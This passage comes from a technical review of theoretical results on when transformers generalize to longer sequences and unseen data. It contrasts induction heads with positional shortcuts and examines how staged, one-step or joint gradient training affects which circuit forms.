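Chen, Ma and Li ask when a sufficient training length can be calculated from the complexity of the target function. The answer depends on how long two different functions in the same class can agree. If two functions give the same answers on all strings of up to 50 symbols but differ on some string of 51, no learner trained only on strings of up to 50 symbols can tell them apart. Picking the simplest function that fits the data is guaranteed to succeed if every pair of functions in the class differs on some string of up to 50 symbols.

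For finite automata with c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough, so a five-state automaton needs strings of at most eight symbols. Chen, Ma and Li also study C-RASP, a small programming language for counting symbols and comparing the counts, which other researchers have linked closely to transformers. For a class of one-layer programs, the sufficient length grows as the square of the largest constant in the program. They also prove a bound for some two-layer programs, in which the first layer checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds various thresholds and the second counts how often it did. These programs don't include an induction head, because no step copies the preceding token.

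Yang and colleagues proved that the sufficient training length has no computable bound in the general two-layer case. Chen, Ma and Li had shown that computing such a bound is equivalent to deciding whether two programs accept the same strings. Yang and colleagues then turned polynomial equations into C-RASP programs, each of which accepts some string only if its equation has a whole-number solution. No algorithm can decide which of these equations are solvable, so none can compute the sufficient training length from the size of the program. The result extends to transformers with two or more layers, and induction heads become practical at two layers.

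Yang and colleagues' result is a worst-case result. Any particular target still has some finite training length that suffices, and for an induction head that length could be short. The result doesn't conflict with the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues require exact agreement on every string, while the two-layer bound guarantees only approximate agreement and depends on the size of the weights.

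They do find a computable bound on training length for transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic. Training strings exponentially long in the size of the program are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Henry and colleagues build on the same kind of model and explain why short strings can suffice. A fixed-precision transformer without positional encodings behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state after leaving it. It can therefore change state only a limited number of times, so strings of moderate length can reveal all of its behavior.

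That property also rules out the kind of induction head that the convergence theorems describe. As a sequence grows, the fraction of A's followed by a B can cross one half any number of times. An automaton that can change state only a limited number of times can't track these crossings. Henry and colleagues note that their class can express an induction head, but only one that retrieves an earlier symbol, not one that keeps exact running frequencies.

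Their main result concerns the trade-off between the length and the number of training strings. Write s for the number of symbols, K for the maximum training length, N for the number of training strings, and C for a threshold that depends on the size of the models. For random strings of any length from K upwards, the error is at most proportional to

1 / (N · P(at least C successes in K trials)), with a success probability of 1/s per trial

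If K is below C, the probability is zero and there is no guarantee. When K equals or slightly exceeds C, adding a few tokens to each string helps far more than adding strings. Suppose there are two symbols and C is 20. With K = 20, the bound requires about a million times as many strings as it would for very long strings. With K = 30 it requires about 20 times as many, and with K = 40 fewer than twice as many.

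For an actual transformer, C can be enormous. One of the two available formulas for it grows exponentially with the dimension of the attention heads, and the other grows quickly with the number of layers and symbols. A threshold still has some experimental support. Yang and colleagues recount earlier work in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit numbers, while training on 30-digit numbers generalized to 60-digit numbers.

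### Length results with gradient training

Huang, Wang and Lee's theorem covers new data and extra reasoning steps, but not longer prompts. Their one-layer model is given examples (x, y) with y = w*·x and outputs a series of estimates of the weight vector w*, each computed from the one before. They prove that gradient flow trains the model to make each estimate by taking one step of gradient descent on the examples.

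In training, the inputs x have the identity matrix as their covariance. The theorem bounds the error for any other covariance whose eigenvalues λ lie between δ/η and (2 − δ)/η, where η is the step size in the training demonstrations and δ is a positive constant. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by roughly 1 − ηλ, and this range keeps that factor between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the eigenvalues can range from 0.2 to 3.8. Along the slowest direction, the error falls to about 12% of its initial value after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50, so the model can reduce the error further by taking more steps at test time than it was trained on. Huang, Wang and Lee also prove that small flaws in the learned weights don't build up as the model reuses its own estimates.

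This is an out-of-distribution guarantee for a gradient-trained model, with the same two-step form as the one for new kernels. But the model uses linear attention, without a softmax. Its attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, so the dilution that limits an induction head on long sequences can't occur.

Huang, Wen and colleagues do analyze a model with softmax attention, and they prove that training it on very short problems lets it solve much longer ones. A problem is a list of links between variables, such as b = +a and c = −b, plus a starting value for one of them. The model works out the values one at a time. At each step it must find the link from the current variable to the next, look up the current variable's value, and apply the link's operation. The model has one layer and no positional encoding, so it finds the right link by matching variable names, and longer problems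 don't introduce position encodings it hasn't seen in training.

The feed-forward layer first learns to apply the operations by training on one-step problems. The attention layer then learns to find the right entries by training on problems with up to two steps. When exactly one operation leads from any given value to any other, the trained model is almost always right on chains of up to order d^(c*) steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c* is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't specify c*. If c* were 1/2, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow chains of about 100 steps.

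The limit comes from the same dilution as in the lone-match calculation. After training, all the irrelevant entries in a two-step problem together get at most about 1/d^(c*) of the attention. Longer problems have more irrelevant entries, but their combined share stays small until the number of steps approaches d^(c*). Sharper attention after training raises this limit but does not remove it.

When several operations can lead from one value to the same next value, the guarantee shrinks to a constant multiple of the training length. Huang, Wen and colleagues attribute this to entries that contain a different operation with the same effect, which draw attention away from the right one. In their experiments, accuracy was nearly perfect at much greater lengths when only one operation could produce the next value, but generalization was poor when several could. They also prove that further training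 on the model's own answers can extend the guarantee to longer chains. Each round doubles the length the model can solve, so it reaches chains of length d after on the order of log d rounds.

In this task only one link leads from the current variable, so the theorem covers the case of a single match, which the induction-head proofs exclude. It doesn't cover averaging over many matches, which is how an induction head estimates a transition kernel.

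## When does training find a positional shortcut instead of an induction head?

In the theorems about Markov chains, the model can represent little apart from an induction head, so training has no competing solution to find. Kawata and colleagues study a model that can also represent a positional shortcut. They prove that the same model, trained in the same way, copies by content after training on some distributions and by position after training on others, and they identify the property of the data that determines which one it learns.

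### The task and the standard for success

The task is the same trigger-copying task used in the opening section's seven-token examples. The design draws on *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), which also analysed training through single gradient steps.

The vocabulary has N symbols, N_trg of which are triggers. For each sequence, Kawata and colleagues pick one trigger and one output token at random. They put ℓ₁ random filler tokens before the first trigger and ℓ₂ between the output token and the second trigger. The output token, which is the answer, is therefore at position ℓ₁ + 2, and the second trigger is at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3.

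In training, the two gaps in each sequence have the same length ℓ, so looking at the midpoint always works, even though ℓ can vary between sequences. At test time, the two gaps can have different lengths.

Under the paper's definition, a model generalizes out of distribution if its top-ranked token is correct for every pair of gaps with T ≤ L − 1 and every choice of tokens, where L is the number of positions the model has encodings for. This includes sequences longer than any in training, provided they fit within L positions.

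### How one gradient step writes both solutions

The model has a single attention layer. Each position's vector has three one-hot parts, which encode the position, the token there and the previous token. The previous-token part provides the information that an induction head's first layer would otherwise compute, so the attention layer only has to match and copy.

The model has two trainable matrices, both starting at zero. The value matrix turns the attended vectors into output scores, and the key-query matrix determines where the model attends. Training takes one gradient step on the value matrix, then one on the key-query matrix.

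Attention is still uniform during the step on the value matrix. The answer always occurs in the sequence, while any other non-trigger symbol occurs only by chance, so the gradient links each symbol to itself. After this step, attending to a symbol raises that symbol's output score. The model can read the answer from position ℓ + 2, which holds it as its own token, or from position ℓ + 3, which holds it as the previous token.

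The step on the key-query matrix makes the final position attend more to those two places. With one trigger w and one gap ℓ, the result is approximately

W ∝ (1/T) · (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} + prev_w) · (p_T + tok_w)ᵀ

Here p_i marks position i, tok_w marks a position whose own token is w, and prev_w marks a position that comes right after w. The answer's identity doesn't appear because it changes from sequence to sequence and averages out. Multiplying out the brackets gives four rules for the final position:

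| Feature of the final position | Where it directs attention | Role |
|---|---|---|
| It is position T | Positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 | Positional shortcut |
| Its token is w | The position right after an earlier w | Induction head |
| Its token is w | Positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 | Cross term |
| It is position T | The position right after an earlier w | Cross term |

All four rules give the correct answer on the training data, so gradient descent doesn't favor any one of them and learns all four at once. They give different answers only on sequences with unequal gaps.

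Varying the gap in training weakens each positional rule relative to the content rule. Let q_ℓ be the probability of gap ℓ in training, and T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3 the corresponding sequence length. The positional rule "from position T(ℓ), attend to position ℓ + 2" gets a contribution only from sequences with gap ℓ, so its strength is q_ℓ/T(ℓ). The content rule "attend to whatever follows w" gets a contribution from every sequence, so its strength is Σ q_ℓ/T(ℓ). With N_trg triggers, each has its own content rule and appears in only 1/N_trg of the sequences, which divides the strength of each content rule by N_trg but leaves the positional strength unchanged.

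Suppose there are two triggers, and the test sequence is

x t o x x x x x t

The answer is at position 3 and the midpoint at position 5. Leaving out the cross terms and a common factor, the attention scores are:

| Training gaps | Score of position 5 (shortcut) | Score of position 3 (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The shortcut is twice as strong as the induction head after training on a single gap, but only half as strong after training on six. Including the cross terms narrows both margins but doesn't change which is stronger. Kawata and colleagues trained this example with 16 symbols and plotted the key-query matrix. With gap 3 only, the matrix had a strong entry linking position 9 to position 5 and comparatively weak links between triggers. With gaps 3 to 8, the positional entries were faint and spread out, and the links between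 triggers dominated.

### The max-sum ratio

The comparison between the strongest positional rule and the total content signal gives the paper's measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

R uses ℓ where the derivation has 2ℓ + 3, which changes its value only by a bounded factor. When the gap is always 3, R = 1. When gaps 3 to 8 are equally likely, R is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27.

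| Training gaps | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15, equally likely | 0.20 |
| 3 to 15, equally likely | 0.18 |
| 3 to 8, probability proportional to the gap | 0.17 |

Short gaps weigh more because attention starts out uniform, at 1/T per position, so raising one position's score has more effect in a short sequence. As a result, six gaps from 10 to 15 do almost as well as thirteen gaps from 3 to 15, where the shortest gaps dominate. With K different gaps, the ratio can't go below 1/K, and it reaches 1/K only when the longer gaps are proportionally more common.

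### A theorem with two halves

Theorem 5 assumes infinite data. It also assumes that N_trg is much smaller than the cube root of N, that training sequences are much shorter than N/N_trg², and that every training gap is at least 4. The step size for the value matrix must be at most of order 1, and the product of the two step sizes at least of order (N/N_trg)³ log N. Then there are two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂, both of order 1/N_trg:

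- If R < ε₁, the trained model meets the out-of-distribution standard.
- If R > ε₂, it gets at least one out-of-distribution sequence wrong.

The step on the key-query matrix has to be very large for the softmax to put nearly all of the attention on a position whose score is only modestly higher than the others. As a result, a blend of two mechanisms behaves like one or the other.

To prove that the shortcut fails, Kawata and colleagues take the gap with the largest q_ℓ/ℓ and build a test sequence of the matching total length. They move the first trigger and set every filler symbol to u. The shortcut then directs attention to the filler, so the model outputs u.

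Failure in this sense can be limited to a few lengths. With four triggers and gaps 3 to 8, R is above 1/4. For a large vocabulary and a first trigger at position 2, the paper's score formula puts the shortcut ahead of the induction rule at total lengths 9, 11 and 13, but behind it at 15, 17 and 19. The induction rule also prevails at every even length and every length beyond 19, because no training sequence ended at those positions and the model therefore learned no shortcut for them. The success half can cover longer sequences for the same reason. When no training sequence ended at the final position, the induction rule competes only with the cross term that links triggers to particular positions.

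**How far apart are the thresholds?** Keeping only the largest terms of the score formula, which is reasonable for long gaps and a large vocabulary, content always wins if R is below 1/(N_trg + 1), and the shortcut wins somewhere if R is above 1/N_trg. So the real switch should be close to 1/N_trg. The proof is much looser. With many triggers, its inequalities give success below about 0.06/N_trg and failure above about 6.5/N_trg, a factor of more than 100. With 41 triggers or fewer they give no failure result at all, because the threshold exceeds 1 and R can't. With a single trigger, they give success only if training uses at least 33 different gaps. (The printed lemma for the success half has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof under it is for small ratios, as it should be.)

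The correct token ranks first, but its probability is barely higher than a uniform guess. The small step on the value matrix keeps every output probability within order E[1/T]/N² of 1/N, where E[1/T] is the average of 1/T over the training data, and training never updates that matrix again. With 1,000 symbols, sequences of about 20 tokens and a hidden constant of 1, the correct token would get a probability of 0.00100005, against 0.001 for a uniform guess. The theorem establishes that the model attends to the right place, but not that its loss is low.

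This result is still unusual because it also proves failure. A theorem that proves only success leaves open whether training needs the theorem's conditions or only the proof does. For example, the experiments with near-zero entries suggested that the floor on transition probabilities in the theorem for unseen kernels may be needed only for the proof. Here, the failure half shows that this training procedure does need varied gaps. Because both thresholds shrink as 1/N_trg, the extra difficulty with more triggers comes from the training rather than from a loose proof.

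Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. In the copying task, the shortcut is exactly right on every training sequence, so even infinite data doesn't expose it. In the solvable attention model of *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024), by contrast, the positional mechanism is only a simpler approximation, and it gives way to a content-based one once the amount of data passes a threshold.

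### How many sequences, and which ones?

Theorem 6 replaces infinite data with separate random samples for the two steps. The same two outcomes hold with high probability, with thresholds of the same order, if the sample sizes are at least

- (N³/N_trg²) · (Σ√q_ℓ)² for the key-query matrix, and
- (N⁵/N_trg²) · (Σ√q_ℓ / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ))² for the value matrix,

each multiplied by a power of log N. This is a finite-sample guarantee for sequences the training distribution never produces, and the convergence theorems for Markov chains, which work with the population loss, don't offer one.

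For 16 symbols, two triggers and gaps of 3 to 8, the formulas give about 6,000 sequences for the key-query matrix and 38 million for the value matrix, before logarithmic factors. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number for the value matrix by 32. A more diverse gap distribution also needs more sequences, because (Σ√q_ℓ)² equals K when K gaps are equally likely. Longer gaps further increase the number needed for the value matrix by shrinking Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

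Proposition 8 concerns a different quantity, the computation for one forward pass, which grows roughly as the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore look for the distribution with the smallest average ℓ² among those with R ≤ 1/N_trg. The optimum uses the gaps 1, 2, …, N_trg, each with probability proportional to the gap. At least N_trg gaps are necessary because R can't be less than one over the number of gaps. With exactly N_trg gaps, the constraint holds only if every q_ℓ/ℓ is equal.

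For ten triggers, the saving over uniform distributions is substantial:

| Training gaps | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10, probability proportional to the gap | 55 |
| 10 to 26, equally likely | 348 |
| 1 to 12,367, equally likely | about 51 million |

All three satisfy R ≤ 1/10. Widening a uniform distribution that starts at 1 is inefficient, as the last row shows, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. The number of gaps therefore has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers.

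The recipe is a guide to the shape of the distribution, but not to its exact range. The proposition sets the threshold at exactly 1/N_trg, while Theorem 5 gives only its order. With the constants in the proof, ten triggers would need at least 190 gaps. The optimum also uses gaps 1 to 3, which Theorem 5 excludes. If the gaps have to start at 4, the lowest average ℓ² for ten triggers rises to 97, using gaps 4 to 13, again with proportional probabilities.

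### What the experiments found

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer model with the two-step procedure on 8,192 sequences. They drew the gap uniformly between a minimum and a maximum, tried every pair of limits from 3 to 15, and tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. As predicted, accuracy tended to rise with the maximum when the minimum was fixed, and the model needed a larger maximum to generalize when there were more triggers.

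They also counted two kinds of error that the analysis predicts. In one, the model outputs the token at the midpoint. In the other, it outputs the token at the earliest position that held an answer in training, regardless of where the second trigger is. The cross term from trigger to position explains the second kind, since it is strongest for the shortest gap and does not depend on the final position. Midpoint errors were most common when the minimum and maximum were close together, and both kinds became rarer as the maximum grew. The counts are slightly inflated because the token at the wrong position is sometimes the correct answer by coincidence.

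A model could score 100% on these tests and still fail by the theorem's definition. Every test sequence had the same total length as some training sequence, so the experiments didn't measure performance on longer sequences or on even lengths. The tests also left out the shortest training length, where a uniform distribution makes the shortcut strongest. The step sizes were outside the theorem's range as well. The value matrix had a step size of 1,000, while the theorem allows a constant of order 1.

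A second set of experiments is closer to ordinary practice. The model had three layers, with feed-forward blocks, separate key and query matrices, and no previous-token part in its embedding. AdamW, a standard optimizer, trained all the weights together on 32,768 sequences with 32 symbols and one trigger. Training on more varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both kinds of error, though the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

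This is good evidence that the effect isn't an artifact of the two-step procedure. It doesn't test the predicted dependence on the number of triggers, because there was only one trigger. Training also stopped as soon as accuracy on equal gaps passed 90%, so the maps show which solution the model had reached by then. Longer training might move the boundary in either direction.

### Other layers and other encodings

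The theorem covers one attention layer with absolute positions, trained for one step per matrix, and assumes the previous token is already available at each position. In a real induction head, a layer has to learn to copy that token, which is a separate problem with its own threshold. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer that learns only this copying step. With softmax attention, the layer averaged over the whole context until it had about 300 training examples, then switched abruptly to attending to the previous token. The paper's theory describes which attention pattern the data favor, not whether an optimizer reaches it, but training with a standard optimizer confirmed the transition. Kawata and colleagues identify training the copying and matching layers together as an open problem.

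Joint training can be analyzed in some settings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies an attention-only model whose layers all train together, on data in which blocks of tokens can have random positional offsets. Random offsets go further than varied gaps, since they make absolute positions a poor guide to where the answer is. The main theorem shows that weights which start in a certain low-dimensional family stay in it during training. This limits which circuits can form but doesn't bound the error for new spacings.

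Kawata and colleagues also leave open which shortcuts appear with relative positions. The midpoint rule shouldn't work with them, because the answer is ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, and an encoding that measures only distance would need a different distance for each gap. According to *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026), a relative encoding can carry a positional rule to longer sequences only if the required distance settles on a single value. The distance the midpoint rule requires keeps growing.

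Training on only one gap allows a different shortcut. With ℓ = 3, the answer is always four places back, so a head can learn that distance and ignore the tokens. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-layer heads to copy the token a fixed distance back, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. A head with rotary encoding, a common relative scheme, selected the right distance at every length they tested, and when the task was to copy the previous token, it was still 83% accurate at 48 tokens. A head with learned absolute positions fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

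In that task, looking a fixed distance back is the correct rule. On single-gap trigger data, the same tendency would be harmful. With a relative encoding, a head that has learned to look four places back would make the same mistake at any length, whereas an absolute shortcut applies only from final positions that occurred in training.

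## Does it matter that layers are trained one at a time, or for one step?

Training layers one at a time, or for one step, affects which weights training reaches, but not what those weights do on new data. Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for unseen kernels depends only on the final weights, so it would hold for any training procedure that ended with the same weights. It is an open question whether ordinary training, which updates all the weights together for many steps, reaches them.

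### What freezing the other layers buys

As derived earlier, the gradient on the first layer depends only on fixed properties of the data as long as the second layer's attention is nearly uniform. Freezing the second layer keeps that attention nearly uniform, so a proof needs only one ranking of the candidates for the whole stage.

If the second layer sharpens at the same time, the prediction changes and the ranking can change too. In one of the earlier two-symbol examples, each token repeats the one two places back with probability 0.95 if the token in between is 0, and 0.65 if it is 1. The staged training of Chen and colleagues selects only lag 2 here, dropping lag 1, which is also a true parent. The table shows what happens when uneven attention is put into their gradient formula, for a model that already matches on lag 2 and has a very long sequence to read. These values are calculated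 from the formula, not taken from a published result.

| Attention to a lag-2 match, relative to a non-match | Gradient signal for lag 2 | Gradient signal for lags 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.070 |

Once a match gets more than three times the attention of a non-match, the gradient favours the pair that includes the missing parent. By then, staged training has frozen the coefficients that select lags, so they can't change in response. Staging may therefore be partly responsible for the omission that made this kind of head fail on the noisy XOR data. The calculation doesn't prove that joint training would recover the parent.

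### Would the stages separate by themselves?

Chen and colleagues split training into three stages mainly for convenience. They expect the same sequence when all the weights train together, because the stages progress at exponential, polynomial and logarithmic rates.

I would expect the rates alone not to settle this, because each describes a stage in which nothing else moves.

 When everything trains together, the sharpness a starts growing at once. In the formulas of Chen and colleagues, its early growth rate is the average score of the sets of lags, while the coefficients move at a rate proportional to a/C, where C is the sum of the squared coefficients. If all the weights have the same learning rate, then by the time the sharpness reaches a, the logarithm of the ratio between two sets' shares has grown by roughly

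(2a² / C) × (difference in their scores / average score)

Suppose the difference equals the average. If all seven coefficients start at 0.01, as in the staged simulation, C is 0.0007, and the ratio has grown by a factor of about e²⁸ by the time a reaches 0.1, so selection finishes while the attention is still almost flat. If the coefficients start at 1, C is 7, and the ratio has grown by only a third by the time a reaches 1. Whether selection comes first therefore depends on the starting size of the coefficients, which doesn't appear in the comparison of rates.

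Chen and colleagues also trained all the weights together on the data from their staged simulation, where the parents are at lags 1 and 2. For this run, they restored the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which the theory leaves out. In the head they plotted, the query and key matrices stayed close to zero and the value matrix became roughly a multiple of the identity, which supports leaving them out.

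Lag selection went less smoothly. Early in training, the wrong set, lags 2 and 3, was in the lead. The correct set, lags 1 and 2, overtook it later, and the loss fell sharply. But the correct set's share ended at about 0.6 instead of 1, and two other sets ended at about 0.2 each.

According to the theory, the correct set should lead from the start. It may not have done so in this run because each copying head began with only 57% of its attention on its own lag, far less than in the staged simulation or the theorem. As a result, the features for "lags 2 and 3" didn't yet measure clean matches on those lags. The change of leader also looks like the switch in the table above, and a single run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

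### What a share of 0.6 means for new data

Chen and colleagues base their case for generalization on the exact GIH, where one set of lags has a share of 1. A model with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is a different estimator, and the size of the difference depends on which sets hold the remaining 0.4.

Suppose there are three symbols, all contexts are equally common, and a = 5. With a share of 1 on the true parents, positions that match on both parents get 95% of the attention. If the other two sets are lag 1 alone and lag 2 alone, that figure falls to 91%, and the rest of the attention goes disproportionately to partial matches. This is close to the softened matching that D'Angelo and colleagues found useful on short sequences.

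If the other sets are lags 1 and 3 and lags 2 and 3, matches on both parents get 86%. About four-fifths of that goes to positions that also match on lag 3, which isn't a parent. These are only a third of the useful positions, so the estimate is noisier than the GIH's. (The second layer of the jointly trained model also compares the copied tokens directly, so these shares don't describe all of its matching.)

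In both cases, if a kept growing, attention would eventually concentrate on positions that match both parents, and with enough context the counts would converge to any new kernel with the same parents. The mixture could therefore still generalize. But the bound that puts the trained model within order L^(−1/8) of the GIH doesn't apply, because its proof needs the share of the selected set to approach 1. Chen and colleagues ran their tests on longer sequences and other priors on the model trained in stages, so those tests don't show that the mixture generalizes.

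### Which layer learns first?

Nichani and colleagues train the first attention layer before the second, but several other analyses find that the parts nearest the output learn first.

The earliest of these is *Birth of a Transformer*, by Bietti and colleagues (2023). All their sequences come from one fixed Markov chain, except that certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same output token within a sequence. They showed that an induction head can form in three gradient steps, one on the output matrix and then two on attention matrices. When they trained everything together, the model learned the fixed chain's transitions faster than it learned the induction head.

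*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) analyses two training steps on Markov chains, with a new transition kernel for each sequence. Its model has no softmax, and it replaces the first layer with one weight per distance and the second with a single matrix that compares symbols.

With two symbols, the first step pushes the comparison matrix towards matching like with like, but it gives the distance weights almost no useful information. Up to smaller terms, the push on the weight for looking k places back is proportional to (t − k)(t − k + 1)/2, where t is the sequence length. With t = 100, that is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous token and 1,275 for the token 50 places back. A one-step analysis of this layer would therefore wrongly pick the current token. The weight for the previous token becomes the largest only after the second step,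 when the comparison matrix has begun to match symbols.

Edelman and colleagues prove that two steps can reach the counting solution, but they change the training data between the steps, an approach called curriculum learning. The second step uses only "hard" chains, which carry the most information about the solution. So even in this small model, the proof doesn't describe ordinary training.

Standard two-layer, attention-only transformers, trained with all their weights updating together, first predicted from overall token frequencies. They kept doing so for a long time, then switched quickly to counting pairs of tokens. When the training distribution made overall frequencies uninformative, the switch came much sooner, even when measured on the original distribution, so the simpler solution appears to have delayed the induction head.

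Shortly before the switch in these runs, the first layer attended more to positions an odd number of places back. The averages calculated earlier for a two-symbol prior have the same pattern, positive at odd distances and zero at even ones. This supports the staged theory, since the fixed-attention gradient also describes something that happens in joint training, at least for a while.

The two orders can be reconciled. Nichani and colleagues start the second layer at a small multiple of the identity, so it already matches identical tokens before training begins. If it started at zero, the first layer would get no gradient. They therefore set by hand the matching that the first step produces in the model of Edelman and colleagues.

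*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer first learns a simple rule and then abruptly acquires an induction head. The training target is a mixture of the two, where the simple rule is to copy the token two places before the last one. The layers are trained one at a time, although the abstract describes the analysis as covering the entire training process. The first layer has a single parameter, which trains alone until the layer copies the preceding token perfectly, and then stays fixed. The abrupt transition happens afterwards, while the second layer trains.

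The plateau before the transition lasts for a time proportional to

(1 + α*)² · L · log(1/σ) / w*²

where α* is the weight of the simple rule relative to the induction head, L is the sequence length, σ is the starting size of the parameters and w* sets the sharpness of the target head. Doubling the sequence length doubles the wait, and so does starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. This explains how an induction head can appear suddenly even when its first layer is already in place. It doesn't cover the time the two layers need to find each other.

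### Does the output layer have to come first?

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* that the order in which layers are trained can determine whether training works. Their model has one attention layer and an output layer, and its task is to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol that isn't given in advance.

Taking one gradient step on the attention and then training only the output layer fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the step size. When attention starts uniform, its first gradient contains too little information about the target because the output weights don't yet favour it. Training succeeds for every target if it takes one step on the output layer, then one on the attention, and then trains the output layer further.

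They tested the same schedules on a simplified induction task with 50 symbols. The first attention layer was fixed in advance, so each position already held the token before it.

| Training schedule | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 3.90 | 2% |
| Output only | 2.70 | 16% |
| One attention step, then output | 2.58 | 26% |
| One output step, then one attention step | 3.20 | 100% |
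| Output step, attention step, then output | about 0.001 | 100% |
| All weights together | about 0.001 | 100% |

A uniform guess would have a loss of 3.91. So after one step on each layer, the model ranks the right answer first but gives it little probability, much like the model Kawata and colleagues train with one step per matrix.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems for Markov chains. Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fix the output so that attending to a token raises that token's probability, which gives the attention layers an informative gradient from the start. Kawata and colleagues train their value matrix before their key-query matrix, which is the order that works here. The first attention layer was fixed in the induction test, so the test doesn't show which of two attention layers should be trained first.

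The order in the staged proofs poorly describes ordinary training, where the output layer must also be learned. That order may matter less in wider models. On a task that needed several heads, training the attention alone reached 94% accuracy, about the same as the three-phase schedule. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several randomly initialized heads, some outputs may favour a target symbol by chance, so their attention gets a useful gradient immediately.

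### Training every weight from zero

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) do not train the model in stages. Their model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of dimension D. The model is a two-layer disentangled transformer with 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64.

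They prove that these weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace if all of them start at zero and follow the gradient of the population loss. The first attention layer accounts for three of the dimensions, the second for twelve and the output layer for four.

The proof uses a symmetry of the data: rotating or reflecting all the items and labels together leaves the distribution unchanged, so the expected gradient can't change either. For one block A of a weight matrix's gradient, this means EAEᵀ = A for every rotation or reflection E. Flipping the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries are zero, and swapping two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal. The block must therefore be a multiple of the identity, which one number describes. A similar argument covers the blocks for positions. The weights start at zero, which has this form, so they keep it at every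 later step.

This argument doesn't require a frozen layer or flat attention. But the theorem only rules out certain values of the weights, so a model whose weights stayed at zero would also satisfy it.

In experiments, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the others, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the final item attend to the label whose copied item matches it, and one outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the loss fell in nearly the same way but slightly sooner. They observed that the other 16 don't matter but did not prove it.

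Their second theorem assumes that only the three numbers are trainable, that the inputs are orthonormal and that the query always refers to the last pair. Under these assumptions, they prove that the output number passes 1/2 first, then the second-layer number, then the first-layer number. The output number takes time proportional to N, the number of pairs, and the other two take time proportional to N². Training with 1,000 pairs instead of 100 therefore takes about 100 times as long.

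The wait grows with the square of the length N because an untrained first layer averages over everything, passing on only about 1/N of the signal the second layer needs, and the attention and output dilute that signal by another factor of N. Wang and colleagues start with a perfect first layer and find a wait proportional to N. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that training in stages removes one factor of N and makes the induction head look easier to learn than it is.

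An attention score of 1/2 is also an early milestone. It gives a match only 1.65 times the weight of a non-match, so a match among 200 other tokens would get less than 1% of the attention. Getting 90% would take a score of about 7.5. The theorem therefore shows when the head starts to grow, but doesn't establish that the finished head is accurate.

### When several circuits can win

Musat and colleagues' 2026 paper on inductive reasoning extends the argument to transformers of any depth and to a class of tasks that includes matching on several tokens and following a chain of associations. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the family has 28 dimensions, and weights inside it stay there during training. The main theorem keeps the value matrices fixed, so even here not every weight is trained.

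Ordinary random starting weights lie outside the family. In experiments, such weights moved towards it during training, but Musat and colleagues state that they prove only that weights that start in the family stay in it, not that weights that start outside it move towards it.

Joint training also lets circuits compete, which the reduced models mostly rule out. In one of their settings, common tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorize, while rare tokens can be predicted only from the context. The model learns the memorized associations first. Once it has, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

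f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its former size, where f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. With f_r = 0.05 and f_v = 0.10, the fraction is 0.145. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context multiplies the gradient by b, which partly compensates.

Staged proofs leave out one way a model can fail on new data, in which memorization leaves the induction head with little gradient. If 1% of training queries involve rare tokens and common tokens always have their usual partners, memorization alone answers 99% of the queries, and the induction head gets 1% of the gradient it would otherwise get. If training stopped once the model had memorized the common pairs, the model would look nearly perfect in training but fail on a test made up of rare tokens.

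The starting weights matter too. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting values and found that these values determined which circuit formed, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The size of a circuit's own starting weights didn't reliably predict whether it would form. For example, a large starting value in layer 2 helped the circuit that uses layers 1 and 3. All three circuits apply the same rule, so which one forms needn't affect predictions on new data, but it would if one of the possible circuits were a positional shortcut.

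### Is there a joint-training guarantee for new data?

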